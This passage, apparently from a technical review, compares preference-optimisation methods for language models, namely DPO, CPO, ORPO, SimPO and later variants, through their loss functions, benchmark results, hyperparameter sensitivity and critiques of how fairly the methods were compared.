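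Yuan and colleagues argue that the reference stabilises training and should be ignored only when it favours the rejected response. Their method, HyPO, follows this rule and outscored both DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The full version also used a better reference model and an extra margin. Without these additions, its average lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 models shrank from 8.9 to 4.7 points, but the remaining lead suggests that a reference is worth keeping for some pairs. When a pair is mislabelled and the reference correctly favours the rejected response, HyPO pushes the model harder towards the wrong answer than DPO does.

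### CPO: a likelihood term as the anchor

CPO replaces DPO's reference model with one that gives every response the same probability. The reference terms then cancel, and Xu and colleagues added the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[S(y_w)-S(y_l)]\big)-S(y_w)$$

where S(y) is the total log-probability of a response under the model in training. Like DPO's loss, the preference term on its own would let both responses become less probable. The SFT term counters this by rewarding a high probability for the chosen response. It therefore ties the model to the chosen responses in the data, not to the model it started as.

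Xu and colleagues justified dropping the reference model by proving that, up to a constant, CPO's preference term is an upper bound on the DPO loss with an ideal reference model, whose output distribution exactly matches the preferred data. DPO normally uses the SFT model as its reference, so the theorem doesn't show that CPO approximates DPO in practice.

Xu and colleagues designed CPO for machine translation. They started with ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, and trained only 12 million added parameters on about 22,000 pairs covering ten language directions. Most source sentences had three translations, one each by GPT-4, ALMA and a person. Two scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, rated all three, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. The rejected translations were often good but slightly flawed. When they were replaced with scrambled copies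 of the chosen translations, the KIWI-XXL score for translation out of English fell from 85.7 to 83.1.

| Model | Out of English: KIWI-XXL | Out of English: XCOMET | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA before training | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| SFT on chosen translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |
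| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |

CPO did better than SFT and DPO on every measure and beat GPT-4 when translating out of English. The models that scored these translations had also picked the training data, which could have inflated their scores, so Xu and colleagues retrained with only one of the two models choosing the pairs. Both models' scores still improved. Four bilingual annotators also rated English translations of 400 Chinese sentences, giving an average of 4.86 out of 6 for ALMA and 5.16 after CPO.

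These tests are good evidence that CPO improved translation, but weaker evidence for dropping the reference model. Adding CPO's SFT term to DPO also improved DPO significantly, so that term may account for much of CPO's lead over plain DPO.

### Totals, averages and length normalisation

CPO scores a response by its total log-probability, which falls with every extra token. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −120, and the rejected one has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −200. The chosen response scores 80 higher. With β = 0.1, CPO's preference term has a margin of 8 and a loss of about 0.0003, so that term gives the model almost nothing more to learn from the pair.

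The average log-probability per token, however, is still higher for the rejected response (−1.0) than for the chosen one (−1.2). These averages correspond to typical token probabilities of 37% and 30%. The chosen response has the higher total only because it is shorter.

If the labels were swapped, the longer response would be the chosen one, and its total would be 80 below that of the shorter response. Its average would have to rise from −1.0 to above −0.6 for its total to overtake the shorter one's. Meng and colleagues argue that this pressure inflates the probability of long sequences and can make the model degenerate. ORPO and SimPO avoid it through length normalisation, which divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens.

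### ORPO: SFT and preference learning in one stage

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) motivate *ORPO* with a weakness of SFT. When they trained a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen responses from Anthropic HH, the log-probabilities of the rejected responses also rose. SFT teaches the model the general style of a dialogue, which chosen and rejected responses share, and does not penalise the rejected ones.

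ORPO adds such a penalty to SFT. It starts from the pre-trained model and needs no earlier SFT stage. Let P be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. The odds and the loss are

$$P(y\mid x)=\exp\!\left(\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}\right),\qquad \mathrm{odds}(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{1-P(y\mid x)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log P(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

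where |y| is the number of tokens. The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds ratio. Since P is an average over tokens, these are not literally the odds that the model will write the whole response.

For the pair with averages of −1.2 and −1.0, the odds are 0.43 and 0.58, so the odds ratio is 0.74. The SFT part of the loss is 1.2 and the preference part is 0.85 before weighting. Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for their Mistral models, which reduces the preference part to 0.085. ORPO at this setting is mostly SFT, and the SFT part also keeps the model from degenerating.

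Hong and colleagues used odds rather than probabilities in ORPO because the log of the odds ratio is always further from zero than the log of the probability ratio. If the chosen response has probability 0.5 and the rejected one 0.4, the log of the probability ratio is 0.22 and the log of the odds ratio is 0.41. With plain probabilities, the model would have to lower the rejected response's probability further to reach the same loss. They argue that this suppresses too many tokens while the model is still learning the basic task.

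In another run, with OPT-350M, ORPO lowered the log-probability of rejected responses and raised that of chosen responses about as much as SFT did. That run used λ = 1.0, four to ten times the values used for the paper's main results.

### The original tests of ORPO

Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with SFT, PPO and DPO on OPT models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using a reward model as the judge. ORPO clearly beat SFT and PPO at every size. Its win rates against DPO, from the smallest model to the largest, were 42%, 49% and 71% on Anthropic HH and 49%, 51% and 58% on UltraFeedback. They interpreted this as ORPO's advantage growing with scale, but all three models are very small.

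The larger models were evaluated on AlpacaEval 2. Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) had a win rate of 6.35% after ORPO and 0.78% after SFT followed by DPO. Llama 2 7B reached 9.44% with ORPO, while the outputs of the DPO model trained for the comparison were too poor to evaluate. DPO evidently failed in these set-ups, so the results are weak evidence of how ORPO compares with DPO when DPO works.

The fairest test was against Zephyr β, a Mistral 7B model that other developers had trained with SFT and DPO. Two ORPO versions of Mistral scored 11.33% and 12.20%, compared with 10.99% for Zephyr β. The standard errors are about one point, so the models are roughly level. ORPO matched a two-stage model with one stage, which supports the claim that a separate SFT stage is unnecessary. A separate stage may still help, since Meng and colleagues later got better results by starting ORPO from an SFT model.

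ORPO runs two forward passes for each pair and DPO runs four, since DPO has to process both responses with both models.

### SimPO: average log-probability and a target margin

SimPO uses the average log-probability per token as its reward and has neither a reference model nor an SFT term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w)-a(y_l)]-\gamma\big)$$

Here a(y) is that average for a response y, β only scales the reward, and γ is the target margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. For the same pair, with β = 2 and γ = 1, the rewards are −2.4 for the chosen response and −2.0 for the rejected one, so the margin is −0.4, which is 1.4 short of the target. The loss is 1.62 and the pair has a weight of 0.80, whereas under CPO's preference term it counts as already learned.

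The chosen response reaches the target when its average log-probability exceeds the rejected response's by γ/β, or 0.5. Training can keep widening the gap past this point, unlike in IPO, because the loss is still 0.69 there and continues to fall as the gap grows. As with DPO and IPO, both responses can become less probable in the process.

### The original tests of SimPO

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two ways. In the "Base" set-ups, they took a pre-trained model through SFT and then trained it on UltraFeedback. In the "Instruct" set-ups, they started from the developers' released chat models, generated five responses from each model to every UltraFeedback prompt, and used a small reward model to pick the best and worst. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard. The ranges for CPO reflect conflicting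 figures in the paper.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 / 1.3 | 17.1 / 12.6 | 6.2 / 3.3 | 26.0 / 22.3 |
| CPO | 9.8 / 5.8–6.9 | 23.8 / 22.6 | 10.8–12.3 / 5.8–11.6 | 28.9 / 28.8 |
| ORPO | 14.7 / 7.0 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 28.5 / 25.8 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 40.3 / 32.6 |
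| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, although the 1.2-point lead is well within the margin of error. CPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard for Mistral-Instruct, but CPO's responses were about 50% longer, and Arena-Hard did not correct for length. DPO beat both CPO and ORPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four set-ups, so dropping the reference model does not in itself give better results.

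Meng and colleagues tuned the baselines more than was usual in 2024. They tried four learning rates for every method and searched over each method's own settings. They chose the sampling temperature for Llama-3-Base using DPO and applied it to all methods. But SimPO had a larger grid than DPO. Combined with the four learning rates, its two values of β and six of γ made up to 48 combinations, while DPO's three values of β made at most 12. The paper gives each method's best result, so a larger grid also means more chances of a lucky score.

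When Yuan and colleagues reran the methods with a smaller hyperparameter grid, SimPO again beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four set-ups, by 3.3 to 6.4 points, and CPO again scored below DPO. However, their DPO model for Mistral-Base scored 22.6%, compared with 15.1% in the SimPO paper, a difference larger than any of SimPO's original leads over DPO.

### Which parts of SimPO matter

Length normalisation contributes most to SimPO's performance. Without it, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% on Mistral-Base and from 32.1% to 19.1% on Mistral-Instruct, and the model produced long, repetitive text. Setting the target reward margin γ to zero lowered the win rate less, to 16.8% on Mistral-Base and 30.9% on Mistral-Instruct. Raising γ made the model rank more held-out pairs correctly, but beyond a certain point its responses got worse.

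Meng and colleagues also added length normalisation to DPO while keeping the reference model. On Mistral-Base this raised DPO from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost level with SimPO, so length normalisation could explain nearly all of SimPO's lead there. On Mistral-Instruct the same change lowered DPO from 26.8% to 21.7%. They attribute the difference to the data, because chosen and rejected responses differed systematically in length only in the Base set-up.

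With no reference and no SFT term, SimPO relies on how training is run. Meng and colleagues credit a low learning rate, varied training data and language models' general resistance to forgetting, and they found that the KL divergence stayed fairly small. Their later tests on Llama-3-Instruct, with labels from a stronger reward model, show how much depends on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | GSM8K | MMLU |
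|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by nine points and lowered the GSM8K score by almost 20. Meng and colleagues had released the model trained with the highest learning rate. But on Gemma 2 9B, changing the learning rate made little difference, and SimPO preserved the model's mathematical ability.

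An SFT term like CPO's offers some protection, but it can lower chat performance. Adding one to SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% in a separate evaluation, but cut the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

### Why β and γ are hard to choose

The best settings varied widely, even within the SimPO paper. Dividing γ by β gives the gap in average log-probability at which a pair reaches its target:

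| Set-up | β | γ | Target gap per token (γ/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, stronger labels | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |

The target gap for Mistral-Base is nearly seven times the one for Mistral-Instruct. Relabelling the Llama-3-Instruct data alone moved the chosen β to 10, far above the original search range of 2.0 to 2.5.

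Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, explain this through the gradient. The push on a pair whose averages differ by Δ is proportional to β[1 − σ(βΔ − γ)]. With γ at zero, raising β from 5 to 10 roughly doubles the push on a pair the model ranks wrongly by 0.5, from 4.6 to 9.9. For a pair it ranks correctly by 0.5, the push falls from 0.38 to 0.07. A higher β therefore corrects mistakes more strongly and filters out pairs the model already ranks well. The best β depends on how many pairs of each kind the data contain.

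The best γ also depends on the data. Fan and colleagues point out that γ uses a single number to replace the reference model's margin in favour of the chosen response, which differs from pair to pair. If two responses share most of their tokens, their average log-probabilities can't differ much, so a large γ sets a target gap that makes little sense.

To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B on two kinds of data. On pairs with small reward gaps, the win rate was 49.5% at γ = 1 but only 3.2% at γ = 6. On pairs with large gaps, it stayed between 30% and 32%. But they used β = 2 for the small gaps and β = 10 for the large ones, so γ = 6 meant a target gap of 3 per token on the small-gap pairs and 0.6 on the large-gap pairs. The collapse is clear evidence that β and γ have to be chosen together, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

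Liao and colleagues argue instead that γ is the dominant setting and that β mostly rescales the updates. Their algebra doesn't establish this, because β also appears inside the sigmoid and so changes the relative weight of pairs. In their experiments on Mistral-Base, training curves and validation results looked similar across settings while MT-Bench scores varied sharply, so developers may not be able to choose β and γ without running the final tests.

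Fan and colleagues' alternative, ξ-DPO, divides the difference between the two averages by the absolute value of their sum, which cancels β and keeps the result between −1 and 1. They set the target, ξ, from the distribution of these values before training. ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, but only by 69.0% to 68.7% on a test of writing database queries, where a program checks the answer. Results still depend heavily on the choice of ξ. On Llama 3 data with small gaps, the win rate was 57.5% with ξ at the 95th percentile and 19.2% with ξ at the 99.9th, the setting they recommend for data with large gaps.

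## Comparisons with equal tuning

A fair test trains DPO and a variant from the same model, on the same data, with equally thorough tuning. Several groups have attempted this since 2024. In the most thorough attempt, SimPO led DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by less than one point, compared with about four in a similar set-up in the SimPO paper. The clearest remaining difference was between pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between two responses' scores, and pointwise losses, which push each score up or down separately.

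### One pipeline for eight methods

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight methods using the same two-stage training. They first applied SFT to Llama and Mistral base models using UltraChat, a collection of about 208,000 synthetic conversations. They then trained the resulting models with each method on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The pairwise methods were DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. The pointwise methods were APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), a relative of ORPO with separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses.

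The search covered at least six values of β and up to four learning rates for each method, and took about 651 GPU-days in total. It was not perfectly equal. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SimPO had one learning rate and a fixed ratio of γ to β, while DPO had three learning rates. In the SimPO paper, SimPO had the larger grid.

In the search, DPO worked best with β well below the original default of 0.1, at 0.01 for Llama 3B, 0.005 for Mistral 7B and 0.003 for Llama 8B. At β = 0.1, a pair whose log-ratios are 40 apart has a weight of 0.018 in the next update. At β = 0.003 its weight is still 0.47, so almost every pair keeps influencing the model throughout training. Comparisons that don't include such low values may underestimate DPO.

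IPO's best β on Llama 8B was 0.001, which sets the target gap at 500, or more than 1.6 per token in a 300-token response. Most pairs probably never reached this target, so its being finite may explain little of IPO's good results.

### ORPO with a separate SFT stage

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback to test whether ORPO's one-stage design helps. The original one-stage ORPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. When they ran SFT first and then trained with only ORPO's preference term, the win rate rose to 24.1%. DPO reached 23.4%, which is level with ORPO given standard errors of about 0.8 points. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 17.5% and ORPO 15.3%, which is also within the margin of error.

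Adding a separate SFT stage did not produce this gain when ORPO's loss still included its SFT term. The win rate was 13.4%, slightly lower than for the one-stage version. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that ORPO's preference term already raises the probability of the chosen response, which could make the SFT term redundant.

They also added a parameter, β, that multiplies the difference in log-odds in ORPO's preference term. Tuning β raised ORPO's win rate by another 3.5 points in the main Llama 8B set-up, and ASFT's by 8.3 points. The "ORPO" in their remaining comparisons therefore has a separate SFT stage, no SFT term in its loss and a tuned β. Its results show that the odds-ratio score works well, but they don't support one-stage training.

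### The split between pairwise and pointwise methods

The table gives each method's best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for both Llama models and its best Arena-Hard win rate for the larger one. The last column gives the average accuracy of Qwen 2.5 14B on six mathematics tests after training on mathematics data. Answers to these tests can be checked without a judge model.

| Method | Type | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
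|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO (modified) | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
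| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

On Llama 8B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise method, by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. Every pairwise method also beat every pointwise method on Mistral 7B. On Llama 3B, the average gap was only 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 but 1.4 on Arena-Hard. The two groups also did not differ clearly at summarising Reddit posts, an easier task on which all eight methods won at least 87% of comparisons and seven won more than 90%.

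The differences among the pairwise methods are too small to rank them. SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points on Llama 8B. In the SimPO paper, it led by 3.8 points on Llama-3-Base, which was also trained with SFT and then on UltraFeedback. The two results are only roughly comparable because the starting models are different versions of Llama, but DPO scored much higher here (26.8%) than in the SimPO paper (18.2%).

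These scores are also the best from each method's grid, so they may partly reflect luck. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore averaged the top three settings for each method. ORPO fell from first to last among the pairwise methods, but its average of 25.7% was still well above the highest pointwise average, 22.8%.

They tested the split between pairwise and pointwise methods by comparing it with all 70 ways of dividing the eight methods into two groups of four. On Llama 8B, the pairwise-pointwise split gave the largest difference on all four measures, so its p-value was 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest this test can give. But the pairwise and pointwise methods often differ in other ways too.

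Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a cleaner test with two further scores, from AlphaPO and f-DPO, keeping each score the same and changing only how the loss used it. On Qwen 14B, the pairwise version of AlphaPO averaged 31.6% on the mathematics tests and the pointwise version 29.2%. For f-DPO, the figures were 28.4% and 27.5%. The gaps on Qwen 7B were only about 0.2 and 0.3 points. This is better evidence that the pairwise form itself matters, though more in some set-ups than in others.

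The comparison did not include KTO, so the result doesn't directly show that KTO is worse than DPO. Of the methods compared, APO-Zero is the most similar to KTO, but it lacks KTO's moving reference point.

### Prompt-level bias as an explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the split to differences between prompts. A model may give high scores to all responses to one prompt and low scores to all responses to another. They call the average score for a prompt its bias, which doesn't affect how responses to that prompt rank against each other.

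Pairwise losses ignore this bias, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves their difference unchanged. Pointwise losses don't. Suppose the chosen response has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. The ranking is already right, but the ASFT loss falls if both scores fall together, since its slope with respect to a shared shift is

$$\sigma(3)+\sigma(1)-1 \approx 0.95+0.73-1=0.68$$

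The model can therefore reduce its loss on this pair without improving the ranking. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this uses capacity the model needs for harder pairs. The two kinds of loss give similar results when the task is easy enough that the model has capacity for both, or so hard that it can't do much of either.

Experiments on tiny neural networks with one to eight hidden units, each repeated 1,000 times, tested the idea. Without an artificial prompt bias in the data, all the losses were equally accurate. When the data had this bias, the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses was clearest at three hidden units and disappeared above four. Pointwise losses also removed more of the bias, as the explanation predicts. The trained Llama 8B models showed the same pattern of bias, but the results for the 3B models were mixed.

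The experiment shows that the mechanism can produce such a gap, but not that it caused the gap in real language models. The theory is also hard to test because it predicts no gap on either easy or hard tasks. After seeing the results, Gorbatovski and colleagues classified UltraFeedback as hard for Llama 3B and Reddit summaries as easy. A stronger test would be to measure difficulty first and then predict where the gap will appear.

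### How much SFT data these methods need

Using the same pipeline, Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data from 1% to 100% of UltraChat before training on all the preference pairs. With 5–10% of the conversations (roughly 10,000 to 21,000), both pairwise and pointwise methods reached at least 95% of their full-data scores on AlpacaEval 2. Pairwise methods generally scored higher than pointwise ones once SFT used more than 5% of UltraChat.

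The methods differed more when the SFT stage used less data. DPO and IPO did best with 1–5% of UltraChat, perhaps because the reference model limited how far training could go wrong. But the experiment reused the settings found with the full SFT data, and others might have suited the weaker starting models better. The experiment also did not measure how many preference pairs each method needs.

### Testing the parts separately

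Comparisons between whole methods can also mislead because many variants share parts. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) identified seven changes that recur in DPO variants and tested them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They made the preference pairs from the model's own responses, as in the SimPO paper's Instruct set-ups. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the average of the raw and length-controlled win rates, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

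| Change | Added to DPO | Added to DPO with length normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +1.8 | – |
| Mixed reference | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Scaling by the reference model's uncertainty | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Selecting pairs by rejection sampling | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Target margin, as in SimPO | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Squared loss, as in IPO | −1.2 | – |
| SFT term on the chosen response | – | −2.3 |

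Only length normalisation clearly helped on its own. Many of the other modifications changed the win rate by less than the standard error of a single raw win rate, which was about 1.5 points. The SFT term did the most harm, consistent with Gorbatovski and colleagues' result for ORPO.

Adding SimPO's target margin to DPO didn't help when DPO kept its reference model. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that the margin stands in for the reference model SimPO lacks, and Fan and colleagues later gave the same explanation. Zhao and colleagues' "mixed reference" is a weighted average of this constant margin and the real reference model's margin. It helped only when combined with length normalisation, so testing components one at a time can miss useful combinations.

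They also found that when the chosen and rejected responses have similar average token probabilities, ORPO's preference term behaves like SimPO without a margin, with β equal to 1/(1 − P), where P is the rejected response's average token probability. If P is 0.37, β is about 1.6, not far from SimPO's usual values. This makes it less surprising that the two methods scored similarly once Gorbatovski and colleagues had removed ORPO's SFT term.

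Zhao and colleagues further tuned RainbowPO, SimPO and DPO and trained all three for three epochs. RainbowPO, which combines the helpful changes, had a length-controlled win rate of 51.7%, compared with 48.4% for SimPO and 43.7% for DPO. But RainbowPO is their own method, and they chose its parts and settings using the same benchmark they reported its score on.

SimPO's lead over DPO also depended on the judge and the number of epochs. After one epoch, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, SimPO led by 10.0 points. With three epochs and further tuning, the lead fell to 4.8 points because DPO improved much more than SimPO. With Llama 3 70B as judge of the same outputs, SimPO led by 0.8 points on the length-controlled measure and trailed by 1.7 points on the raw win rate.

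### Settings can matter more than the method

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO) across a wide range of settings, not only at each method's best. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium model with each method, which took about 86,000 GPU-hours in total. They then used a reward model to score the responses to prompts from a different data set.

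At their best settings, the three methods differed by less than 0.05 points in average reward, on a scale where DPO scored 1.6. In direct comparisons, DPO's responses beat SimPO's 47.5% of the time and lost 51.1% of the time. However, DPO's performance fell more sharply away from its best settings. When the comparison used each method's 75th-percentile run, DPO's win rate fell to 44.3%. A developer who can try only a few settings may therefore do better with SimPO or LN-DPO, even if DPO is just as good after a full search.

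Unlike Ahrabian and colleagues, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that methods with a reference model were generally less likely to lose quality at poor settings. The two groups may have observed different kinds of failure. Ahrabian and colleagues' grid for DPO included β values as high as 0.5, and many of the weaker runs barely improved on the SFT model. A reference model can keep the trained model from degrading without ensuring that it learns much. LN-DPO, which also uses a reference model, was more stable than plain DPO, so the stability Ahrabian and colleagues found in SimPO may come from length normalisation rather than the lack of a reference model.

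In the most detailed study of DPO's own settings, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (October 2026) trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, varying both β and the learning rate. They estimated Elo ratings, which convert win rates against other models into a single scale. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, so the best would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. The best setting was 176 points above the SFT model, while the worst ones were below it.

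For comparison, the best SimPO and DPO models in Ahrabian and colleagues' study were almost evenly matched. The studies used different models and judges, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but poor settings can clearly make one method look much worse than another even when their best results are close.

Settings that worked well on one model often did not work well on others. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the same nine settings at every model size by their average score on chat benchmarks. The rankings were similar for the 0.6B and 1.7B models, and fairly similar for the 4B, 8B and 14B models, but tended to reverse between the two groups. Changing the preference data also had a large effect. On the 8B and 14B models, the setting with the best average across all eleven benchmarks for another data set had the worst average for UltraFeedback.

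Validation loss was also a poor guide to the best setting. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest validation loss had the worst average on the chat benchmarks. The best setting also depended on the goal. At 4B, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ worked best on chat benchmarks, while one five times as high worked best on tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities. Short trial runs were a better guide. After about 30% of training, the correlation between the intermediate and final rankings was between 0.63 and 0.90 across the five model sizes.

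Mahadik and colleagues studied only DPO and used only one random seed per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But their results suggest why comparisons with default settings can produce false rankings. A default may suit one method at one model size and fail for another.

A larger search gives a method more chances to score well by luck, but this usually matters less than missing a method's best settings. The SimPO paper's grids had up to 48 settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO. If both methods were equally good, every setting had the same true performance, and scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 48 runs would beat the best of 12 by only about 0.6 points on average. Luck alone would be unlikely to explain SimPO's leads of four to six points, but missing DPO's best settings could.

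### Twenty variants with fixed settings

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on the instruction-tuned model Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Li used each method to train the model on its own answers to GSM8K problems, with five random seeds per method, and also tested the results on GSM8K. None of the variants significantly outperformed DPO, which solved 49.8% of the problems on average. SimPO did significantly worse, at 38.2%.

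Comparing so many methods creates a risk of false positives. If none of the 19 variants truly differed from DPO and the tests were independent, there would be a 62% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a result needed a p-value below 0.0026. This makes false positives rare but real improvements harder to detect.

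ORPO scored 53.9%, 4.1 points above DPO (p = 0.013), and a variant called DPOP scored 3.9 points above DPO (p = 0.019). Both leads would have passed the usual significance threshold, but neither passed the corrected one. With five runs each and standard deviations of about 2.3 points, a variant would need a lead of roughly six points to do so. Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but this can't be right if a four-point lead was not enough. The study therefore rules out large gains under these settings, but not gains of a few points.

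ORPO's lead may come from its SFT term. In a separate comparison at the same model size, SFT on GSM8K's own solutions scored 54.4%, higher than DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. Imitating good solutions is useful when problems have definite answers, but an SFT term lowered chat scores in the experiments with Llama 8B.

Li used the same learning rate throughout and did not tune each method separately. Li describes the settings as published defaults, but the settings table lists a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5 for SimPO. That β is at least 20 times lower than the usual range of 2.0 to 2.5 given in the survey *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (2024), which is the range that SimPO's inventors originally searched.

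This raises SimPO's target gap, γ/β, to 5, compared with 0.12 to 0.80 in the SimPO paper. Even if the model gave every token in the chosen response a probability of 1, it would reach the target only when the typical token in the rejected response had a probability below 0.7%. SimPO also gives wrongly ranked pairs barely more weight than correctly ranked ones. A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 0.5 per token has a weight of 0.63, and one that it ranks correctly by 0.5 has a weight of 0.61. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.50.

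The learning rate may have been unsuitable too. Li used 10⁻⁶, and in tests by SimPO's inventors, training with SimPO at that rate lowered a Llama 3 model's GSM8K score by about 21 points. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics on the 7B and 14B Qwen 2.5 models, the best learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁷ and the best β was 20, which is 200 times Li's value. SimPO's poor result at 1.5B is therefore weak evidence against the method.

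### Random seeds and a hidden error

A programming error in Li's original code hid random variation between training runs. Changing the random seed normally changes the order in which a model sees its training data, but a PyTorch component that shuffles the data always used seed 0, so most repeated runs were identical.

After correcting this, Li retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. DPO's score fell from 51.2% in the original single run to an average of 49.1%, and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. The order of the methods stayed the same. At 3B, two DPO runs that differed only in their seed scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

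The error's effect on the comparison of 20 variants is less clear. Twelve of them finished with identical training losses on all five seeds, which suggests that some of the runs were not independent. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points in this comparison but only 0.6 in the corrected three-seed runs. With the smaller standard deviation, ORPO's lead would have been significant even after the Bonferroni correction.

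Li estimates that the choice of loss function changes scores by only about one point, compared with 50 for model size. The one-point estimate seems too low, because the three methods with a reference model differed by 3.2 points at 1.5B after the correction, and the 20 variants spanned almost 16 points.

### SimPO's lead at 7B

Li's most surprising result is that SimPO went from last place at 1.5B to first at 7B with the same settings. The 7B models used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters instead of the whole model. GSM8K's usual scoring requires the answer in a particular format. A more flexible version searches for answers in other formats but can pick out the wrong number.

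| Method at 7B | Required format | Flexible scoring |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO led by 2.0 points under the usual scoring but trailed DPO by 4.0 points under the flexible version, so its first place depends partly on how the test extracts answers. Li acknowledges that format contributed to the change in ranking and suggests that methods without a reference model learn it better.

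The 2.0-point lead is also uncertain because each score has a standard error of about one point on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. In addition, Li retrained models with properly varied seeds only at 1.5B and 3B, so the 7B ranking in effect relies on one run per method.

To check whether LoRA explained the change, Li compared it with full training at 3B and found little difference. But format had a much larger effect on those models. Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7% under the usual scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. Under flexible scoring, the three methods with both scores all did worse than the untrained model. The 3B results are therefore weak evidence against an effect of LoRA at 7B.

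### Small differences on other tests

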